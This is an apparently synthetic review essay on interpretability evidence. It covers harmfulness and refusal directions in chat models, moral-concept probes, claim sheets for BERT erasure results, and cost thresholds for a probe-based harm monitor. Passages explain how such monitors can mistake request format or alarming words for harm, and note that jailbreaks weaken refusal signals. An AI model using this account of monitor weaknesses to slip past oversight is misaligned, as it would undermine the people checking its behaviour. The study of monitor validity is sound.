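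Harm covers things as different as violence and breaches of privacy, so monitoring may need more than one harm direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found high accuracy for most of them. But it used only 10 prompts for each kind and took its harmless examples from Alpaca, so the probes could have learned differences in format.

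Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, controlled for this more carefully. The study used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosine similarity between pairs of probe directions averaged about 0.26, so the directions overlap somewhat but remain distinct.

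Six directions for non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013 when built in the same way. When all six used one shared set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. A shared comparison set can therefore make unrelated concepts look similar. This matters for Maruyama and Pace because they compared every category of harm with Alpaca. They found violence close to general harm and privacy further away, but some of this arrangement was already visible before training, when the model couldn't have learned anything about harm.

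Reblitz-Richardson also tested the theory's prediction that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The test found no sign of these groups, but six concepts can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so no result could have reached the usual level of statistical significance. Care and sanctity clustered together most often, in 10 of 16 layers.

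Moral dilemmas were only partly combinations of these concepts. The directions for the two concepts in conflict accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated concepts. Each single-concept probe was trained on just 32 pairs of sentences. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, so the overlap between the directions might reflect emotional intensity, which the study didn't rule out.

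### Whether the findings conflict

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that probes trained on standard collections mostly detect the format of a request, and Zhao and colleagues' that a direction distinct from refusal can change a model's stated judgment of harm. Both claims can be true of the same model, because a probe uses whatever separates its training examples, even if the activations also encode harmfulness. The findings would conflict only if Wang and colleagues had shown that the activations contain no information about harm beyond the wording, or Zhao and colleagues that their direction contains no information about format.

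Maruyama and Pace come closest to connecting the two, but they used the cleaned requests only to test how well their directions detect harm. For steering, they measured how often the model refused, not whether it judged a request to be harmful. A fuller experiment would start with requests in groups of four: a harmful and a harmless request, each written both in the style of AdvBench and in the style of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmless requests should contain alarming words, and some of the harmful ones should not. Researchers could then:

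1. Build a harmfulness direction as Zhao and colleagues did and measure how much its reading changes when only the format, only the vocabulary or only the harmfulness changes.
2. Build a second direction from examples in which harmfulness is uncorrelated with format, vocabulary and refusal.
3. Steer with both directions, and with random ones, by amounts that occur in ordinary requests.
4. Ask the model whether the request could cause harm in half of the trials and whether it is safe in the other half, so that "No" isn't always the answer for a harmless request.

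If the second direction still changed the model's judgment in both versions of the question, this would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of harmfulness that doesn't depend on these features of wording. If only the original direction worked, the model's judgment might rely on format or vocabulary, in which case Wang and colleagues' criticism would apply to the model as well as the probes.

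## Writing a result as a graded claim

In a short summary, Zhao and colleagues' results could easily become "the model represents harmfulness", and Wang and colleagues' could become "the model doesn't represent harmfulness". These summaries would contradict each other even though the results don't.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often the wording of a paper goes beyond its evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence, with refusal as their example:

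- If a probe predicts refusals, this is an association. It supports "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here".
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this supports a claim about that intervention under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism.
- A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered.

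One study used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports (95% interval 44% to 63%). This estimate is rough, because when seven language models repeated the classification with fixed instructions, their results ranged from 34% to 66%.

It also depends on the meaning of "encodes". The instructions put this word at the highest level, so using it to describe a probing result overstates the result by two levels. Yet a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Even people trying to standardize the vocabulary use the word in two ways, so other readers will probably disagree about its meaning too. It is safer to state what the experiment measured.

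### Evidence profiles

Some AI safety researchers propose giving each claim an evidence profile that lists its support under three headings. Signal quality is how reliably one can detect the behavior from the activations. Causal validation is whether suppressing the representation removes the behavior and strengthening it produces the behavior. Specificity is whether the representation matches only the behavior it is named after. If it does, intervening on it should leave unrelated abilities intact, and its reading should stay low for similar but different behaviors.

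The main example is a direction that supposedly stands for planning a cyberattack. If it were also active during ordinary debugging and security competitions, the earlier results on detection and steering would still be correct, but the direction might stand for long technical reasoning in general. In the sample profile, the AUROC is 0.96 and both causal tests succeed. The direction also passes tests on other behaviors and on counterexamples, but nobody has compared the competing interpretations. The profile's conclusion is that the evidence for the proposed meaning is strong, pending that comparison.

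This conclusion seems too strong without the comparison that would separate attack planning from technical reasoning. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the direction detects and influences attack planning in the cases tested but may track something broader.

The proposal acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure specificity, that researchers may interpret the same evidence differently, and that a representation may behave differently in untested situations. Another problem is that the sample profile records the causal tests with check marks, so an intervention that changes the behavior in 5% of cases could get the same mark as one that changes it in 95%.

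### Other proposals for reporting evidence

Joshi and colleagues' checklist has seven items. Researchers write down what they measured, the level of evidence their method provides, the level their claim needs, and whether the two match. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. The checklist includes much of the same information as an evidence profile, but it starts from the sentence the researchers want to write.

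In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers making causal claims should list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. An erasure experiment, for example, assumes that the eraser removed all of the concept and that the loss of this concept, not of something else, changed the behavior.

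Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. But the two people who classified these papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't know what the later sections contained. A closer look at ten papers is better evidence. None of the ten had such a section either, although six discussed some of their assumptions.

A clear causal effect can also fail to show what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other regions, so it doesn't measure what the silenced region contributes. The paper offers principles to return to as evidence accumulates,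 rather than a fixed checklist.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework, grades claims that a particular part of a model carries out a particular computation. Its *Verdicts* lists five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. A claim can also be "underdetermined", if the evidence fits several explanations equally well, or "disconfirmed". Each verdict includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the most important missing test and the scope of the claim.

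To leave the lowest tier, a claim needs evidence that removing the mechanism changes the behavior. This rule is too strict when a model stores the same information in two places, because removing one copy may not change the behavior. A claim about that copy would then stay in the same tier as a result from probing alone, even if changing the copy reliably changed the output.

The framework is more helpful on agreement between methods. Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families* points out that two intervention methods can fail for the same reason, such as other parts of the model compensating for the change. Agreement between an intervention and an analysis of the model's weights is more convincing, because compensation can't affect an analysis that doesn't run the model.

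Some proposals don't allow partial success. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites a definition under which an explanation is valid only if it is about the model itself, refers to real entities within it, traces a chain of causes and makes testable predictions. A probing result doesn't trace a chain of causes, so it isn't a valid explanation under this definition, even if it is good evidence for a weaker claim.

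Barez and colleagues propose comparing methods on five dimensions, one of which is how well people can understand the explanation. That dimension matters to anyone who wants to use an explanation, but an explanation can be easy to understand and still be false.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) show in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* why a report should include the details of its method. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods made direct comparison impossible. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop minimum guidelines and revise them publicly, as other fields have done for gene-activity experiments and for grading medical evidence. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

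### The strongest sentence that each pattern supports

Some papers already match each result with a permitted conclusion. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which uses language models to predict brain activity, has a table with a "permitted interpretation" column. Removing certain language-related quantities from the models often made the predictions worse, but the effect wasn't specific enough to meet the study's criterion. The table therefore lists these quantities as useful for diagnosis and a claim about shared computations as needing more evidence.

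The table below does the same for an invented model that sorts a company's emails and puts urgent ones first. The researchers have found a direction for urgency in layer 12.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Decodable only | A linear probe on layer 12 predicts which held-out emails are urgent. |
| Decodable beyond controls | Urgency is easier to predict from layer 12 than from word counts. |
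| Stable under rewording | The probe's score changes little under these rewordings. |
| Erasing it harms behavior more than random erasure does | In sorting emails, the model uses linearly encoded urgency or something closely correlated with it. |
| Changing it has the predicted effect | Changing the encoded value to "urgent" is enough to move an email up the queue. |
| Specific against named rivals | In these tests, the direction tracks and affects urgency much more than it does anger or exclamation marks. |
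| Decodable, but erasure has no effect | Urgency is decodable from layer 12, but the model can sort these emails without the information that the eraser removed. |
| Decodable, but steering has no effect | The direction predicts urgency, but adding it doesn't change how the model sorts emails. |
| Steering works, but erasure has no effect | The direction can move emails up the queue, but the model can also sort them without it. |
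| Causal, but not specific | Steering with the direction moves emails up the queue and also makes the model's replies angrier. |
| Decodable, but mostly from wording | The probe predicts urgency, mostly from words such as "immediately". |

A result can satisfy one row without satisfying the earlier ones. For example, a direction can have the predicted effect on the queue even if nobody has tested it on reworded emails. Each sentence should also include the figures, such as the probe's AUROC and how far the emails moved.

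Results are often mixed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, such as one to write JSON and one to write plain text. The direction that best separated the cases steered the model poorly and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, steered it better. It is therefore fair to write that the cases are decodable along the first direction, but not that this direction controls which instruction the model follows.

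*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but that removing it did not completely erase the language. The paper describes the direction as a "causally useful part of a broader, potentially distributed representation", which fits both results. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) also qualifies its result. It reports that the strength of the evidence for a medical claim can be read from the activations, but it attributes most of this signal to the words in the claim.

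### A claim sheet for BERT

A claim sheet lists the figures behind a claim and what nobody has tested. The sheet below compares part of speech with phrase boundaries in BERT, using results from Elazar and colleagues and from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points of word-prediction accuracy, which was about 94% before erasure.

| | Part of speech, 12 types | Phrase boundaries |
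|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | BERT-base, last layer, word visible | The same |
| Data | English Universal Dependencies | English OntoNotes |
| Probe accuracy | 92.3% (most common label: 31.8%) | 85.1% for starts, 83.1% for ends (most common label: about 59%) |
| Effect of erasure | −32.2 with nullspace projection, −7.3 with mean projection, −3.9 with LEACE | +0.2 for starts and +0.3 for ends, with nullspace projection |
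| Rival: general damage | Random erasure costs 4.5 points at most | Random erasure costs 0.3 points at most |
| Rival: loss of other information | Accuracy recovers when the correct labels are added | No loss to explain |
| Uncertainty | No intervals; a second run of nullspace projection gave −21.2 | No intervals and no second run |
| Tests not run | Nonlinear erasure; changing one part of speech to another | Mean projection and LEACE; nonlinear erasure |

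Accuracy could stay the same even if BERT's other predictions changed, so Elazar and colleagues also compared all the probabilities before and after erasure. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. It was 0.01 for phrase boundaries, the same as for random erasure. For part of speech it was 3.21, compared with 0.36 for random erasure. This makes the result for phrase boundaries more convincing.

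Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments on phrase boundaries, because the data were unavailable and they expected no effect. Their expectation is reasonable, but the sheet still has to list these tests as not run.

BERT's last step makes some use of linearly encoded part of speech, or a close correlate, but can predict visible words without linearly encoded phrase boundaries. The effect of erasing part of speech depends on the layer. When *LEACE* repeated that experiment, erasure had only a mild effect before layer 8.

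### A claim sheet for harmfulness

The second sheet is for Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. It has more gaps, and some of the relevant evidence comes from other models.

| | Harmfulness direction |
|---|---|
| Model | Chat models, including Llama 2 |
| Position and layer | Last token of the request. The layer may matter, since in Llama 3.1 8B directions for harm and refusal are most distinct in the late layers. |
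| Data | Harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts |
| Effect | Adding the direction changes the answer to "could this cause harm?" from "No" to "Certainly" for a cake recipe. Subtracting it does the reverse for a bomb. |
| Uncertainty | These are two examples. A general claim needs the share of requests for which the answer changes, with an interval. |
| Rival: refusal | Cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1 in Llama 2, and adding the refusal direction doesn't produce "Certainly". |
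| Rival: format | Not ruled out. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 79% of harmless requests that kept the sentence structure of harmful ones. |
| Rival: alarming words | Not ruled out |
| Tests not run | Varying harmfulness, format and vocabulary separately; asking whether the request is safe, so that "No" would mean harmful |

Zhao and colleagues have further evidence against refusal as the explanation. Training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the reading of harmfulness. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal much. Neither result is evidence against format or vocabulary as the explanation, since the requests may still have looked harmful.

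Their abstract describes this signal as the model's "internal belief of harmfulness". By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, a belief must also be coherent, for example across negations and rewordings, and these results don't establish that the signal is.

A paper might make the binary claim "Chat models represent harmfulness." A graded version would be: "In chat models such as Llama 2, adding one direction at the end of a request can make the model classify a harmless request as harmful. This direction is largely separate from the refusal direction, but it may partly reflect the wording or format of requests." The graded version is longer, but other researchers can see from it which experiment to do next.

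### Why an average would mislead

Combining the rows of a claim sheet into one score can be misleading. Suppose the company with the email model has two candidate directions for urgency. It scores each direction from 0 (no better than a control) to 1 (the best possible result).

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting urgent emails | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Stability under rewording | 0.85 | 0.30 |
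| Effect of steering | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Intervention selectivity | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direction A would make a good monitor but is nearly useless for steering, and the reverse is true of B. The average doesn't show this difference, and neither would any other fixed set of weights that gave the two directions similar totals.

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single score for much the same reason. The framework instead limits a claim to the level of its weakest evidence. This makes sense for claims that a component carries out a computation, because they depend on every kind of evidence. The rule would work badly here because A's lowest score is 0.10 and B's is 0.20, and the company would have to reject both directions for both uses. Only the scores that matter for a given use should be able to rule out a direction for that use.

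### Objections to grading

Graded claims can look more precise than they are. A probe with an AUROC of 0.947 might score 0.91 on another sample. Even a reported interval can be too narrow, because researchers often look at early results, add examples and stop when the result seems clear. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, ten independent tests give at least one about 40% of the time. Repeated checks of a growing dataset share examples, so they raise the false positive rate by less than independent tests would. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes intervals for intervention experiments that remain valid when researchers choose new examples and decide when to stop based on earlier results.

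Mechanistic Validity uses tiers instead of scores to avoid false precision. But tiers can exaggerate small differences, because two almost identical results may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. It is better to report the measurement with its interval and add a tier only if readers need one.

The measurements also have no common unit, so a loss of 4 points after erasure can't be compared with an AUROC of 0.9. Graded claims don't have to rank all concepts by how strongly a model represents them, so researchers can report the measurements separately, as doctors do with blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors can also combine those readings into a risk score, because they know how often people with various readings have heart attacks. Interpretability researchers could do the same for a particular outcome, such as how many lies a monitor misses, if they had enough data on it.

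A harder problem is that no list of rival explanations is ever complete. A direction taken to represent urgency might instead track anger, exclamation marks, the sender's job or something nobody has thought of. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't show which one it is, but testing them with a magnet does.

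Klein recommends naming the plausible nuisance attributes and reporting results for each. Researchers might choose ones that are easy to rule out, so it would help if critics could suggest others after publication, as they could on the public reviewing platform that Lan and colleagues propose. The claim "specific against anger and exclamation marks" is useful even though the list is incomplete. No finite set of tests can establish "specific to urgency", because that would require ruling out every possible nuisance attribute.

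A graded claim is easier to refute when it includes a number. If researchers write that adding exclamation marks moves the urgency score by less than a fifth of the gap between urgent and ordinary emails, an experiment that finds a shift of half the gap contradicts them. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, would make this stricter by having researchers register their prediction before they generate the test data. Some people worry that grading will encourage vague claims that no experiment could refute, which is a fair criticism of sentences such as "the model may partially represent urgency". Joshi and colleagues didn't give credit for such hedges, and classified "may encode" at the same level as "encodes", because a reader who skims a paper may miss the "may".

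### Thresholds for decisions

People who use a probe often need a yes or no, because a monitor either flags a request or lets it through. But deciding what to do with a reading doesn't require the encoding to be binary. A doctor can prescribe medicine above a certain blood pressure even though blood pressure varies continuously.

Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests, and a request has probability *p* of being harmful given the probe's score. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful request and *F* the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when *p·M* is greater than *(1 − p)·F*, that is, when *p* is above *F/(F + M)*. If a missed request costs 99 and an unnecessary human review costs 1, the company should send a request for review when *p* is above 1%. If blocking a harmless request costs 11, the company should block a request only when *p* is above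 10%.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. At a low cutoff, the probe catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 999. About 8% of the flagged requests are harmful, which is enough to justify a review but not a block. At a higher cutoff, the probe catches 70 harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. About 41% of the flagged requests are harmful, so blocking them is reasonable. The company can use both cutoffs on the same probe.

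Zhao and colleagues propose a similar use for their harmfulness direction, in a safeguard called Latent Guard that can catch harmful requests even when the model fails to refuse them. Whether such a safeguard is good enough depends on the errors it makes in actual use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account of validity that requires stating the conditions for a conclusion and giving evidence of how far they hold. For the company, these conditions include its estimate of how common harmful requests are. If only 10 in 100,000 requests were harmful, the higher cutoff would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Fewer than 7% of the flagged requests would be harmful, so the company should stop blocking flagged requests, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed.
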